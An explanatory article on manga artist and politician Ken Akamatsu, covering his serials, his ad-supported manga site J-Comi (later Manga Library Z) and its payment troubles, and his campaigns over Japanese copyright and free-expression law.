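# Ken Akamatsu: from manga artist to member of Japan's House of Councillors

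## How did Ken Akamatsu become a best-selling manga artist?

Ken Akamatsu (born 1968) is a Japanese manga artist and politician. He drew the comedies *Love Hina* and *Negima!*, and since 2022 he has sat for the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) in the House of Councillors, the upper house of Japan's parliament. His career matters to copyright policy because he has experience on both sides of the issue. He started out selling amateur comics in a market that depends on copyright holders' tolerance, and later became a copyright holder with tens of millions of books in print.

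### Doujinshi, Comiket and the weekly magazines

Doujinshi are self-published comics or books. Some are original, but many take characters from a commercial series, usually without formal permission. Kobayashi (2025), in *著作権の「グレーな部分」* (roughly, "The grey parts of copyright"), describes a culture that grew up on derivative works, parody and even tracing. Publishers could often object but mostly don't, because the people who draw these books are also the publishers' keenest customers, and some of them turn professional. The biggest doujinshi fair is Comiket (short for Comic Market), which volunteers have run since 1975, normally twice a year in Tokyo. Small groups of amateurs sell their books directly at tables there, to a crowd of hundreds of thousands.

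In professional manga, by contrast, a weekly such as Kodansha's *Weekly Shōnen Magazine* (*shōnen* means "boy") serialises stories, carrying a chapter of about twenty pages from each of its regular artists. The publisher later collects the chapters in paperback volumes. Newcomers tend to get in through a one-shot, a story complete in a single issue. An editor at the girls' magazine *Bessatsu Margaret* explains in *ときめく漫画作りのために* ("For making manga that thrills") that a popular one-shot can lead the magazine to consider a serial. The editor first discusses the story with the artist, who then sends in a "name", a rough storyboard with simple drawings.

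A manga artist on a weekly deadline needs books that sell, because the volumes matter more to the artist's income than the magazine does. Akamatsu discussed the economics in 2011 with Kentarō Takekuma, co-creator of a well-known parody of manga manuals. *Love Hina, ComiPo! Creators Discuss Future of Manga* (Manry, 2011) introduced their long conversation to English readers. Siliconera highlighted their point that the fee per page had hardly changed over the years while the cost of living rose.

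### Manga by elimination

Akamatsu belonged to the computer club at Kaijō High School in Tokyo. In his second year he wrote *Paladin*, an action role-playing game for the PC-8801 home computer, which the software house BOTHTEC sold across the country. He earned royalties from it but later lost interest in games. He told Takeuchi (2001), a student reporter for Chuo University's magazine, that games were turning into team projects and he liked to work alone. Before going to university, he used diagrams to plan his future, looking for the least risky way to make a living from some kind of creative work, and arrived at manga by elimination.

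Akamatsu enrolled in Japanese literature at Chuo but rarely went to any class except compulsory physical education. He joined the film, animation and manga clubs at the same time. According to Komada (2008), *私費投じ、映画研究会保存フィルムをＤＶＤ化*, an article about Akamatsu paying to transfer the film club's decaying reels to DVD, he spent his first two years on film, his second and third on animation, and his third and fourth on manga. *Run-Away!*, a film he made in 1989 with a crew of first-year students, won a video prize from the magazine *Business Jump*, and for a while he frequented television production companies.

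Akamatsu rejected film and animation for the same reason as games. Both divide the work, and a beginner waits years before he is allowed to make what he wants. He told Takeuchi that in manga a newcomer could suddenly come out ahead, and that if he failed, he would be responsible for it himself. He also considered novels, but found that the literature department taught students how to interpret books and very little about how to write them.

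The drawing came late. He learned it at university by copying better draughtsmen in the clubs, and he admitted to no great attachment to drawing for its own sake. The clubs did leave him with usable skills, though. Animation forced him to draw faces from every side, including the turning heads that many right-handed artists find awkward, and film taught him to compose a scene, which he carried over to the placing of figures in a panel. During these years he also sold doujinshi at Comiket under the pen name Awa Mizuno. He never quite left that world: in 2021 the office of Tarō Yamada, in *赤松健特集* (2021), still listed him as an active doujinshi author. (Yamada is an LDP member of the House of Councillors and an ally, and the document, a "special feature" on Akamatsu, is promotional.)

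Akamatsu first submitted his work to *Weekly Shōnen Sunday*, which suited the romantic comedies he was drawing, but many other newcomers had the same idea and he had no success. He then tried *Weekly Shōnen Magazine*, which ran few romantic comedies, and got work there as an assistant to other artists. Meanwhile, he looked for a job as an editor. He became an artist instead after his one-shot *Hito Natsu no Kids Game* ("One Summer's Kids' Game") won a prize in the magazine's 50th newcomer competition in 1993. It was a special prize from the judges, according to Yamada's office, though short accounts usually call it the newcomer award. Kodansha published the story in *Magazine Fresh* as his debut.

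### Four serials

His first serial, *A.I. Love You*, began in *Weekly Shōnen Magazine* in 1994 and ended in 1997, after moving to a sister magazine; the original edition fills nine volumes. Its hero, Hitoshi Kobe, is a schoolboy who is hopeless at everything except programming and has written a program that talks to him as a girlfriend might. When lightning strikes, the program, number thirty, appears in his room as a girl called Saati, a play on the English "thirty". The comedy comes from hiding what she is and teaching her how people behave, and other programs soon follow her out of the computer. Akamatsu's editor suggested the idea because Akamatsu knew computers and liked romantic comedy. The series never became an anime. It mattered to his later work mainly because it taught him the weekly routine and gave him designs to reuse. Naru, the heroine of *Love Hina*, closely resembles Saati.

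*Love Hina* ran in *Weekly Shōnen Magazine* from October 1998 to October 2001 and fills 14 volumes. Its protagonist, Keitarō Urashima, has twice failed the entrance examination for the University of Tokyo. He wants to study there because he once promised a little girl, whose name he has forgotten, that they would go there together. He takes refuge at his grandmother's inn, finds that it is now a girls' dormitory, and becomes its manager. One of the tenants, Naru Narusegawa, is studying for the same examination.

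*Love Hina* is a harem comedy: an unremarkable young man lives among several girls, each a distinct type, and the story delays his choice between them while accidents throw them together. Akamatsu told Komada that when he began, his outline went no further than a boy who inherits a hot-spring inn, gets into embarrassing scrapes with the girls around him and sits university entrance exams. He had a private university such as Waseda in mind, but his editor wanted the University of Tokyo, the hardest in the country to enter. Akamatsu knew little about its exam and was nervous about the change, though he was later glad of it. It helped the book considerably, because a harem comedy can drift for as long as readers tolerate it, and a yearly exam gave the story regular deadlines and clear results.

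The animation studio Xebec turned *Love Hina* into 24 television episodes, which TV Tokyo broadcast from April to September 2000. Two television specials and a three-part video sequel followed. The DVDs of the television series sold more than a million copies in Japan. In 2001 the manga won the 25th Kodansha Manga Award in the *shōnen* division. Kodansha also published the manga, though its award regularly goes to other publishers' titles. The American publisher Tokyopop released all 14 volumes in 2002 and 2003, among its first books to keep the Japanese right-to-left layout. In 2003 *Love Hina* was among the ten best-selling graphic novels that Nielsen BookScan tracked in the United States. By 2022 the manga series had more than 20 million copies in circulation, meaning copies printed rather than sold. Akamatsu gave the series away online in 2010 to test a new kind of manga site.

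*Negima! Magister Negi Magi* followed in the same magazine from February 2003 to March 2012, and at 38 volumes it is his longest work. Negi Springfield, a ten-year-old wizard from Wales, must complete the last stage of his training by teaching English at a Japanese girls' school while keeping his magic secret from the class. The class has 31 pupils, far more than a reader can tell apart at first, and Akamatsu supplied a class register with a portrait and a few facts for each girl. He then gave them larger roles a few at a time, so that a background character could become the focus of a story years after her first appearance.

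The series begins as a school comedy with a little magic. Within a few volumes, Negi is fighting a vampire from his own class, and a school trip to Kyoto turns into a running battle. The story then gradually moves into tournaments, time travel and a war in another world. The comedy and the battles are linked by the *pactio*, a contract between a wizard and a partner that is normally sealed with a kiss and gives the partner a magical tool. Each new contract therefore appealed to readers of both romantic comedy and battle stories, and the tools gave a very large cast something to do in a fight.

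*Negima!* had more adaptations than anything else he drew: an anime series by Xebec in 2005, a loose reworking by the studio Shaft in 2006, a live-action television series in 2007 and a film in 2011. It is less clear why the manga ended. The last chapters jump ahead in time and resolve the hero's search for his father largely off the page, which seems hurried after nine years. Some fans have blamed a debate then under way over whether publishers should have their own legal right in the books they issue. Akamatsu took part in that debate and spoke at a symposium on it in November 2012, but the evidence for a link is mainly the timing, and he may have had simpler reasons to stop after nine years of weekly chapters.

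*UQ Holder!* began in *Weekly Shōnen Magazine* in August 2013. Tōta Konoe, a country boy who dreams of living in the capital, becomes immortal and joins a secret society of people who cannot die. The story is set in the later 21st century and turns out to be a sequel to *Negima!*, resuming several plotlines left unresolved at the end of that series. It is an action series from the start. Its first instalment carried the Doujin Mark, which shows that an author permits fan-made books. In 2016 the series moved to the monthly *Bessatsu Shōnen Magazine*, reducing Akamatsu's deadlines from nearly fifty a year to twelve. A 12-episode anime came out in autumn 2017. In December 2021 Akamatsu announced that he would run for parliament. He finished the series at 28 volumes the following February and stood for election in July.

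By 2022, Akamatsu's books had more than 50 million copies in circulation worldwide. About 30 million of those were of works other than *Love Hina*, presumably mostly *Negima!*, given its length.

### Drawing for the reader

Akamatsu had chosen manga so that he could work alone, but the weekly schedule made that impossible. Kōmori notes in *マンガプロダクション論（一）* ("On manga production") that artists today usually hire assistants once they have a magazine serial. In 2001 Akamatsu had five, all from Chuo. He did the storyboards and rough drawings himself and left the backgrounds and finishing to them. Even so, he barely met his deadlines and more or less lived at the studio, though he insisted on six or seven hours' sleep. By 2008 he had six assistants. He found recruits by looking at students' drawings at the university festival.

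Akamatsu had programmed computers as a schoolboy, and his studio used them to save some of the labour. For *Love Hina*, the studio scanned the drawn pages into a Macintosh and added the shading there. It also kept a bank of line drawings of rooms and other settings, which it reused and touched up for each scene. Later the studio built backgrounds from three-dimensional models.

Akamatsu told Takeuchi that most of his ideas came out of meetings with his editor, because every magazine has its own character and an artist has to fit it. He looked through most of the manga magazines on sale, including those about mahjong, and relied on his website's message board to learn what people were enjoying. He kept to the standard arrangement of a hero, a heroine and a group of other girls, and said that he did nothing especially new. He believed that genres come back in cycles. Love stories had boomed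 in the days of the 1980s baseball romance *Touch* and then become less popular, and he thought they were due to return.

After *Love Hina*, Akamatsu catered to readers even more. He told Komada that the series had let him do nearly everything he wanted, and that from then on he would give readers what pleased them. He updated an online diary every day to attract them, collected their comments and held gatherings to hear from them in person. He knew that people called this commercialism and did not mind. He thought an author who insisted on showing readers only what the author found interesting was just imposing on them.

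Some of this explanation for his success holds up well. The switch from *Sunday* to *Magazine* was a real decision with a clear result, and he says two of the ideas that shaped his early serials came from editors. The rest calls for more caution. Both interviews appeared in his old university's magazine, which had every reason to present a graduate's career as a lesson in planning, and plenty of artists who planned as carefully and read as many magazines never got a second serial. His method is also limited because a message board collects the opinions of people who already like the work, while most of those put off by it have stopped reading.

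### The sexual comedy

Many people who dislike Akamatsu's manga object to the sexual jokes. Much of the humour in *Love Hina* depends on Keitarō accidentally walking in on girls who are bathing or changing, and getting punched for it. He is about twenty, Naru is still at high school, and another tenant is at middle school. *Negima!* uses similar jokes with a class of 14- and 15-year-olds and a ten-year-old boy as the main character.

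Reviewers at the time mostly treated this as a matter of taste. Tony Chen of Anime News Network enjoyed the *Love Hina* manga and admired its artwork, but he found the endless scenes of Naru calling Keitarō a pervert tiresome, and he agreed with the publisher's 16-and-over rating because of the innuendo. In *The Anime Encyclopedia*, Jonathan Clements and Helen McCarthy were less enthusiastic about the animated version, calling its girls a "standard rack of female anime archetypes". The more serious criticism is that such comedy teaches boys to see girls as things to look at, and that the characters' ages make it worse. In 2016 the United Nations committee on discrimination against women raised a more general form of this criticism with Japan, expressing concern that the country's media often portray women and girls in stereotyped ways, including as sexual objects.

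His defenders reply that the characters are drawings, that the hero's embarrassment is the joke, and that the scenes are a convention that readers of the genre recognise. Yamada's office lists the UN committee's view under "external pressure" and warns that driving out erotic, grotesque or violent material could hamper creative work in general. In October 2020 the online broadcaster ABEMA invited Akamatsu onto a programme about whether the accidental eroticism of boys' magazines was out of date.

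The two sides are partly answering different questions. A critic can think these scenes are bad for the boys who read them without wanting the state to ban them, and a warning about censorship doesn't address that criticism. The warning is relevant to people who do want a ban, and Akamatsu had to deal with such people from about 2010.

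## Why did Akamatsu give manga away through J-Comi, and what became of it?

A manga artist who lives on paperback sales earns nothing more from a series once the publisher stops reprinting it. By 2010 many old manga survived mainly in second-hand shops and as scans shared through the Japanese programs Winny and Share, neither of which paid the artist. Publishers such as Shueisha monitored these file-sharing networks for current hits like *One Piece*, but Akamatsu noticed that nobody was doing the same for out-of-print books. He responded by creating J-Comi, a website that gave such books away with advertisements in them and passed the income to their authors.

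### How the site worked

J-Comi first got the author's consent. Japanese manga artists normally keep the copyright and license a publisher to print the work, so they can usually decide what happens to a book the publisher has dropped. J-Comi then scanned a copy, inserted pages of advertising and posted the result as a free PDF. The file had no copy protection, and any copy a reader shared with a friend still contained the advertisements.

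J-Comi took only out-of-print titles, which kept it from competing with publishers. The restriction also gave some assurance of quality, because a professional editor had already accepted each book.

Illegal scans of many of these books already existed, and Akamatsu proposed to use them. Egan Loo of Anime News Network described the plan in *J-Comi* (2011). Readers would upload the pirated files they had kept, and J-Comi would hold them privately while it contacted the authors. If an author agreed, the site would add advertising to the file and repost it, and the author would receive all of the advertising revenue. If the author refused, J-Comi would abandon the file, which would, in Akamatsu's words, "continue to drift through hell (Winny)". He called the scheme a "purification project" and reassured his readers that everyone had downloaded such a file at least once.

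The plan spared J-Comi much of the work of finding and scanning rare books, since fans had already done it. But it couldn't remove the illegal copies, and someone still had to trace every author and ask permission. Loo (2011) reported in *J-Comi Posted Jubilee Manga by Devil Hunter Yohko's Miyao* that J-Comi posted its second legalised scan, a 1990s series by Gaku Miyao, two days after the site's launch. By September 2011 the site had 103 works in total.

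Akamatsu wanted to treat doujinshi in a similar way. In an interview quoted in *Negima's Akamatsu Wants to Put Dōjinshi on Manga Site* (Loo, 2010), he said that parody doujinshi would become legal if the original authors gave permission, and that both sides could then split the advertising income. He argued that permission would also help the amateurs, because they could then claim copyright too. Pirates often put doujinshi online within hours of Comiket, and an amateur whose own book infringes copyright can do little about it.

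### The *Love Hina* test and the launch

J-Comi began its first public test at noon on 26 November 2010, offering all 14 volumes of *Love Hina* free for a month with six pages of advertising in each. The series was an exception to the site's rule because it was still in print. It was also about the most favourable choice Akamatsu could have made, and few forgotten manga were likely to get the same response.

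The early download figures conflict. Akamatsu reported 200,000 downloads after about ten and a half hours, but Loo (2010), in *Shueisha, Kodansha Collaborate on J-Comi Manga Site*, gave 45,000 for the whole first day and more than 1.7 million by 6 December. That averages over 150,000 a day, so Akamatsu's figure looks more likely, unless the two counts measured different things. Loo (2011), in *J-Comi, Google Work on Comic Viewer With Foreign Support*, put the first month's total at 2.3 million, so about three-quarters of that month's downloads came in roughly the first ten days.

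The site's staff reported that readers clicked on around 10% of the advertisements, and Akamatsu said it looked as if the site could make money. In a second test, which began in January 2011, a 50-page story by Mayu Shinjo, a popular girls' manga artist, earned her 525,000 yen (about US$6,370), or some 10,500 yen a page. Her earnings are little evidence of what old books could make, however, because Loo listed the story as previously unpublished. According to Manry's summary of Akamatsu's conversation with Takekuma that year, Akamatsu acknowledged that big names might make considerably more than Shinjo had, but he mentioned a sum of 50,000 yen for most artists.

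Shueisha and Kodansha agreed to work with the site, and the second test included two series from Shueisha magazines, one of them 18 volumes long. At a press conference in December 2010, Akamatsu called advertising-supported distribution the only way to counter piracy. The publishers did not go that far, and a few months later he and Takekuma agreed that publishers seemed to look down on free manga and still thought of their business as selling books. Lending J-Comi a few titles let them see what happened at little expense.

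Akamatsu had intended to open the site formally on 10 January 2011, but he ran the second test before launching it on 12 April. Accounts of J-Comi give different founding dates because the company dates from January 2008, the first test from November 2010 and the full service from April 2011. The present operator uses 2010 as the founding year.

The advertisements in a PDF never changed, so readers who kept a file for years would keep seeing old ones. Akamatsu was working with Google on a viewer that would choose advertisements by the reader's country, local time and interests. He also wanted fans to be able to add translations and footnotes beside each page.

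### The Tokyo ordinance

While Akamatsu was testing J-Comi, Tokyo was tightening its rules on sexual material in manga. The city's youth ordinance lets officials designate a publication as unhealthy for people under 18. Shops must then keep it away from those readers but can still sell it to adults. In December 2010 the metropolitan assembly extended the ordinance to manga and anime that unjustifiably glorify or exaggerate sexual acts that would be illegal in real life, or sex between close relatives.

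Supporters of the revision argued that a child should not be able to pick up this material in an ordinary bookshop. Many manga artists opposed it, worried about how officials would interpret words such as "glorify" and about publishers turning down stories that might attract a designation. A limit on sales to minors is much narrower than a ban, but a publisher that depends on ordinary bookshops has good reason to avoid a designation.

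Naoki Inose, then Tokyo's vice-governor, named Seiji Matsuyama's *Oku-sama wa Shōgakusei* ("My Wife Is an Elementary Student") as an example of what the city ought to restrict. J-Comi posted it in 2011. Mateo writes in *Manga Library Z Digital Manga Service Shuts Down on November 26* that this brought the site notoriety. It also let people who had only heard Inose's description read the book and judge it themselves. J-Comi had argued for free distribution by pointing to unpaid authors and lost books, but now it was also taking a side in the argument over sexual content. In October 2011 it added a paid service for erotic manga.

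### A new company and a new name

By 2015, Akamatsu was drawing *UQ Holder!* every week and could not also manage the site properly. GyaO, a video-streaming subsidiary of Yahoo Japan, offered him capital and help running it. That June they founded J-Comic Terrace to run the service, which they renamed Manga Library Z. Akamatsu later retired from its management.

The site grew under the new name. By 2024 about 2,000 authors had taken part and the site offered roughly 20,000 volumes. It sold PDFs with a digital watermark and had a premium membership, and its viewer could translate pages automatically into more than 51 languages. A later scheme offered money to people who supplied scans, which the 2011 plan had not done.

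### The loss of payment services

In November 2024 Manga Library Z announced that it would close on the 26th of that month because it could no longer take payments. The company and Akamatsu both blamed trouble with credit card companies. Buyers could download their PDFs again from 5 to 26 December, according to Amber V's *Let's meet again in hell*, whose title comes from the site's farewell message.

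A website rarely deals directly with Visa or Mastercard. The card brands set the rules of their networks, banks sign up merchants under those rules, and payment processors connect the merchants to the system. Manga Library Z's contracts were with processors, which ended them. According to the company, they did so even though it had obeyed an international card brand's request to stop distributing works containing specific words. *Japanese archive of out-of-print manga crowdfunded back into existence* (V, 2025) quotes that statement under a headline that blames Visa and Mastercard, although the statement does not name the brand.

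It is certain that Manga Library Z lost its payment services and closed, but much less clear who decided to cut off the payments. The company is the source for the request over specific words, and even if its account is right, a processor may have acted on a card brand's instructions or out of its own caution. Mastercard, however, said in August 2025, during a similar dispute over adult video games, that it allowed all lawful purchases on its network and had not required game platforms to restrict anything. That statement concerned games, so it doesn't settle what happened to Manga Library Z.

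Other sellers of adult manga had similar trouble. On 8 November 2024 Melonbooks, one of Japan's largest doujinshi shops, announced that it would stop taking Visa and Mastercard from 19 December (SoraNews24, 2024). Tai's *Adult Manga Publisher FAKKU Addresses Payment Processor Issues, Investigates Additional Payment Options* reports that FAKKU lost a longtime payment partner without warning in late 2025. It therefore seems unlikely that Manga Library Z's trouble came from a dispute specific to that site.

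Akamatsu regards the card companies' conduct as a limit on creative freedom, according to Otaku USA's *Manga Library Z Turns to Crowdfunding to Bring Back Site*. Most online customers pay through a handful of card networks, so a seller who loses them has few other ways to get paid. This weakens the argument that a private company may choose its customers and that a worldwide network has to consider countries where drawings that are legal in Japan are not, though the argument is fair for a single shop or bank. The card companies' conduct also affected more than erotic titles, since children's comedies and historical manga went offline too.

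Tarō Yamada, Akamatsu's ally in the upper house, took the matter up with the industry. Anime Corner's *Credit Card Censorship of Anime, Manga, Games* describes a closed meeting of card brands, banks, processors, merchants and government agencies on 25 August 2025. The problem was still current in November 2026, when Yamada and Tsuneyuki Otokawa, president of J-Comic Terrace, discussed it on a panel at a manga conference in Tokyo (MANGA Watch, 2026).

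### Free and paid manga since 2025

J-Comic Terrace asked its readers for 3 million yen (about US$20,000) to reopen Manga Library Z, in a campaign that opened on the crowdfunding site Motion Gallery on 5 February 2025. *Manga Library Z Launches Crowdfunding to Reopen Digital Service* (Pineda, 2025) reported 1,279,055 yen in pledges shortly after the start. The campaign reached its target within 24 hours and had passed 8.8 million yen when it closed at the end of March. Manga Library Z reopened on 25 April.

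The biggest change came on 20 October 2026, when the site began selling about 40,000 volumes from commercial publishers, around twice the number it had offered before the closure. J-Comic Terrace, in *「マンガ図書館Z」約4万冊の有料販売を開始* (2026) ("Manga Library Z begins paid sales of about 40,000 volumes"), explains that advertising rates and page views had been falling. Authors with individual contracts can still offer their work free with advertisements, while the paid volumes carry none. Readers can pay by credit card again, or with PayPay and two other Japanese services. The site restored card payments without giving up adult manga altogether, and still has an adult section with free and paid lists.

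Akamatsu's original model has therefore worked only in part. It brought readers to thousands of books that publishers had given up on and earned their authors money they would not otherwise have had. There is much less evidence that advertising could pay for the site itself. J-Comi initially promised authors all of the advertising revenue, which left none of it for staff or servers. The service took outside capital in 2015, closed when it lost its payment services, needed donations to reopen and now sells the kind of commercial manga it once avoided. This suggests that advertising did not cover its costs, though the size of the shortfall is impossible to know without the company's accounts.

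J-Comic Terrace now mentions Akamatsu only as the site's founder and a member of the House of Councillors. His manga *Love Hina* is still free to read on Manga Library Z, and the site's home page was recommending it in October 2026.

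## What did Akamatsu fight for in copyright and free-expression law, and what did he win?

The artists who sold fan books at Comiket relied on authors and publishers to tolerate their work. In 2011 Akamatsu began to warn that, under a trade agreement, this tolerance would no longer protect them. Opposing that change became his longest campaign. Japan eventually passed a law that spared fan works, though lawyers, event organisers and politicians were as responsible for it as he was.

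### Tolerance and the complaint rule

In Japan, selling a book that uses someone else's characters without permission can be a crime as well as grounds for a lawsuit. The maximum penalty for infringing copyright is ten years in prison, a fine of ten million yen, or both, according to the English translation of the statute in *Copyright Law of Japan*, from the Japanese copyright information centre CRIC.

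Until the end of 2018, however, copyright infringement was a complaint offence, which meant that prosecutors could charge someone only if the copyright holder filed a complaint. Only the copyright holder could bring a civil suit, too, so a doujinshi artist faced neither prosecution nor a lawsuit if the publisher did nothing. In a lecture on the later change in the law, *TPP11協定の発効に伴う改正法の施行について* (2019), the Keio University professor Kōji Okumura said that this gave fan artists a certain peace of mind. But a publisher that had ignored many earlier books could still complain about the next one.

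Copyright holders also have reason to stay silent, and they lose little by doing so. A publisher that formally licensed doujinshi might seem to endorse their contents, which are often pornographic, and would find it harder to object to a particular book.

### The warning of 2011

The Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), a trade agreement that eventually involved 12 countries, including Japan and the United States, was meant partly to bring their copyright laws closer together. In 2007, the United States had asked Japan to let prosecutors pursue copyright infringement without a complaint. The TPP talks were secret, but a 2011 leak showed that the United States was making the same request there, according to JIIMA's *海賊版対策を強化した2020年改正著作権法* (2021), a guide to recent copyright reforms.

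The copyright lawyer Kensaku Fukui explained the implications of the proposed change to Japan's copyright law in an online essay. Akamatsu read it and responded on 31 October 2011. He said the change "would destroy derivative dōjinshi" and that the whole manga industry would lose some of its power as a result (translated in Loo, 2011, *Negima's Akamatsu Warns Against Changing Japan's Copyright Law*).

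The argument was that under a non-complaint offence, the police could pursue a book that the original author was happy to ignore, perhaps because a stranger who disliked it had reported it. A few such cases might be enough to make artists, printers and event organisers give up on anything doubtful. This would then harm professional manga, because many professionals learn their trade by drawing doujinshi, as Akamatsu did.

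Supporters of prosecution without a complaint were mostly concerned about commercial piracy. A pirate can copy hundreds of titles, and under the complaint rule each copyright holder has to discover the copying and go to the police, which is hard for an artist with a weekly deadline and no lawyer. The Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association accepted in December 2015 that the change could help protect copyright holders from serious infringement, but warned about its effect on fan works. Some supporters added that investigators would in practice consult the author before acting, so doujinshi artists had little to fear.

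The piracy argument is good, but it only justifies changing the rule for piracy. The assurance about investigators is weaker, because an artist deciding whether to print 500 copies of a parody can't know what a police officer will think of it, which didn't matter under the old rule.

### The Doujin Mark

Akamatsu proposed a symbol that authors could print on their work to give written permission for fan books in advance, instead of staying silent about them. A fan book that the author has permitted doesn't infringe copyright, so a prosecutor has nothing to charge. Commonsphere, the Japanese arm of the licensing organisation Creative Commons, drew up the symbol, called the Doujin Mark, and its terms, and released it in 2013. *UQ Holder!* was the first series to carry it.

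The mark lets fans draw new stories based on a work and distribute them at doujinshi events, free or for money. It doesn't cover copies of the original pages, and Anime News Network (2017) noted that it also rules out tracing. An author can add a note allowing sales in shops or online. The terms don't restrict what happens in the story, so an author who uses the mark also accepts pornographic versions.

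That probably explains part of its limited appeal. An author may be willing to overlook a book without wanting to approve it in advance. The mark could also hurt fans of series that don't carry it, if people took its absence as a refusal. Another of Akamatsu's ideas, described in Furusato's *Derivative Content and Property Rights* (2021), was for exhibitors at doujinshi events to pay copyright holders for a one-day licence. This would give the holders some income and keep the permission short, but someone would have to run the scheme for thousands of small sellers.

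Most fan works still depend on the tolerance of copyright holders. According to a July 2026 article in the journal *Chizai Prism*, more companies were publishing guidelines for fan works, but many had still said nothing and a wide legal grey area remained.

### From the treaty to the Copyright Act

Akamatsu repeated his warning in early 2015, when the negotiators seemed to be moving towards non-complaint prosecution, according to *Akamatsu Speaks Out Again About TPP's Copyright Issues* (Stimson, 2015). In May, Kazuhisa Shibuya, an official working on the TPP, acknowledged at a government briefing that the negotiations could harm Comiket. That August, Akamatsu spoke about the copyright clauses at a Comiket event run by the campaign group thinkTPPIP.

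The TPP countries reached agreement on 5 October 2015. The text required them to allow prosecution without a complaint for deliberate copying on a commercial scale. But as Stimson (2015) explained in *Fan Work Unlikely to Be Prosecuted Without Rights Holders' Consent*, it had an exception for cases with no major impact on the original work's profits. Japan could therefore join the TPP without exposing doujinshi to such prosecution, if its own legislation used the exception.

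On 21 October the MANGA caucus, a cross-party group of Diet members interested in manga, anime and games, held a hearing on the issue in Tokyo. Akamatsu, who had helped to set up the caucus the year before, attended as a director of the Japan Cartoonists Association. Slides from his 2022 campaign, *同人イベント踏んだり蹴ったり！* (Akamatsu's office, 2022), summarise the discussion. He appears to have argued that the aim should be to stop pirated editions without causing doujinshi culture to wither. Fukui said the treaty left plenty of room for interpretation, so Japan could protect its own culture when it drafted the law.

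The audience may have mattered more than the speeches, because Hiroshi Hase, the caucus's secretary-general, had become education minister two weeks earlier. His ministry oversees the Agency for Cultural Affairs, which drafts copyright law. According to the same slides, Hase told the head of the agency's copyright division to make sure the change did not affect derivative works, manga, anime or games. On 25 November the government promised to limit the new rule so that it would not discourage fan works.

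The agency's advisory subcommittee took the same view in its report of February 2016. Okumura recalled that some members trusted the police to respect authors' wishes, but that most of the discussion was against that view. The Diet passed the legislation that December. It was due to take effect with the TPP, which stalled when Donald Trump withdrew the United States in January 2017. The other 11 countries signed a revised agreement in 2018, and the new rule took effect with it on 30 December that year.

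### Pirated scans and parody doujinshi

Article 123 of the Copyright Act still makes a complaint the normal requirement. Prosecutors can do without one only if the case meets three conditions:

- The offender wants payment for the copying or distribution, or wants to damage the profits the copyright holder expects to make.
- The offender distributes unaltered copies of a work that is legally on sale, or makes copies in order to do so.
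- The copying or distribution would unreasonably damage the copyright holder's expected profits, considering such things as the type of work and the number of copies.

Suppose someone scans the latest volume of a manga and sells the files. The seller wants money, the pages are unaltered and the publisher is selling the same volume. Each file sold may replace a legal purchase, so the sales would normally also cause unreasonable damage. Prosecutors can therefore charge the seller even if the author and publisher don't know about the case. The case would be less clear for a book that has been out of print for twenty years, because there may be no legal sales to damage.

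An artist who sells a parody of that manga at Comiket also wants money, and the original is also on sale, but the parody's story and drawings are new, so it isn't an unaltered copy. The subcommittee added that such books don't compete with the original and so don't unreasonably damage its sales. Prosecutors therefore still need a complaint from the copyright holder to charge the artist. The educational publisher CG-ARTS explains the law with much the same pair of examples.

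However, the parody may still infringe copyright. The author can sue or file a complaint just as before, and the maximum penalty is the same. Selling a doujinshi at Comiket would also not protect it if it simply reprinted chapters of the original.

During the election campaign, Yamada (2022) credited Akamatsu with "blocking" non-complaint prosecution in the TPP talks. That is wrong, because Japan did introduce it for piracy. A timeline on Akamatsu's campaign site (2022) more accurately describes a successful effort to limit it to pirated editions. Akamatsu's particular contribution was to explain a technical point of criminal procedure to a large audience of fans, as a copyright holder whom the change was supposed to help. But Fukui had identified the problem first, Comiket's organisers also gave evidence, and Yamada obtained an assurance from the minister responsible for the TPP. The exception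 was already in the treaty when Akamatsu addressed the caucus, so the hearing can only have influenced how Japan used it.

His prediction that doujinshi would be destroyed remains untested. It concerned a general rule, which Japan never adopted.

### Drawn images and the child pornography law

In 2013 the LDP and its partners proposed making it a crime to possess child pornography. Japan already banned its production and distribution. The draft would also have required the government to study whether manga, anime and computer graphics resembling child pornography were linked to offences against children, and to consider restrictions after three years.

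The case for a possession ban was strong because a photograph of abuse records a crime against a real child, and people who collect such pictures create demand for more. Supporters of the clause on drawings could argue that it only called for research, and that the government ought to know if drawings encouraged abuse. Opponents expected the research to lead to regulation. Loo, in *Manga Creator Ken Akamatsu Wins Seat in Japan's House of Councillors*, reports their complaint that early drafts failed to distinguish pictures of real children from drawings. The clause made drawings a subject of study under a law meant to protect actual victims, though it did not ban any.

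Akamatsu visited the Diet and LDP headquarters and spoke to the party's legal affairs committee about the risks. He also visited Yamada, then an opposition member of the upper house, which began their alliance. The Diet passed the law in June 2014 with the ban on possessing images of real children but without the clause on manga.

This was a clearer victory than the TPP outcome, because the provision was dropped entirely. Akamatsu's part in it is harder to judge, because other creators had objected too and only members of the Diet could negotiate the text. The argument also continued. According to Akamatsu's campaign timeline, petitions to revise the law were still coming in through members of both governing and opposition parties in 2022.

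### The download law

Akamatsu became a managing director of the Japan Cartoonists Association in 2018 and took charge of its work on copyright. He also helped simplify the association's membership application and move it online, and the number of members increased fivefold, according to his campaign timeline. As a managing director, he represented the creators that such laws were meant to protect, just as the government was preparing a very broad anti-piracy law.

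Japan had banned people from knowingly downloading pirated music and video since 2010. After the huge manga piracy site Mangamura became a national scandal, the Agency for Cultural Affairs proposed extending the ban to every kind of work. In February 2019, the copyright scholar Shōji Yamada pointed out that the wider ban would cover screenshots, and that a response to manga piracy had grown to cover everything without a proper study of the damage. Under the proposal, saving an illustration that a stranger had posted on Twitter without permission could be illegal.

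Supporters had good evidence that piracy was a serious problem. The education ministry's material on the bill shows that the three most popular pirate sites aimed at Japan, all of which offered downloads, each received 10 million to 17 million visits a month from within the country. The operators were often abroad and hard to reach, but readers in Japan would at least learn from a ban that they were doing something wrong. Limiting the ban to manga would also have been difficult to justify to novelists and photographers, whose work was on the same sites.

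The Cartoonists Association nevertheless objected to the plan, and Akamatsu put its concerns to the LDP's education committee. He argued that a measure meant to help manga artists should not endanger ordinary people's daily lives. The objection was awkward for the government, which could hardly accuse manga artists of supporting piracy.

At the request of the MANGA caucus's chairman, the legal scholars Takakura, Nakayama and Kaneko proposed an alternative. They recommended banning downloads only when the work was unaltered and the download unreasonably harmed the copyright holder, the same two limits that already protected doujinshi under Article 123. More than 100 researchers signed an emergency statement. Meiji University's intellectual property institute (2019) then checked the handout that the agency had given LDP members. It found that the handout left out four sceptical members of the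 agency's advisory council and split one supporter's opinion into four, so that it looked like the view of four people. The government shelved the bill.

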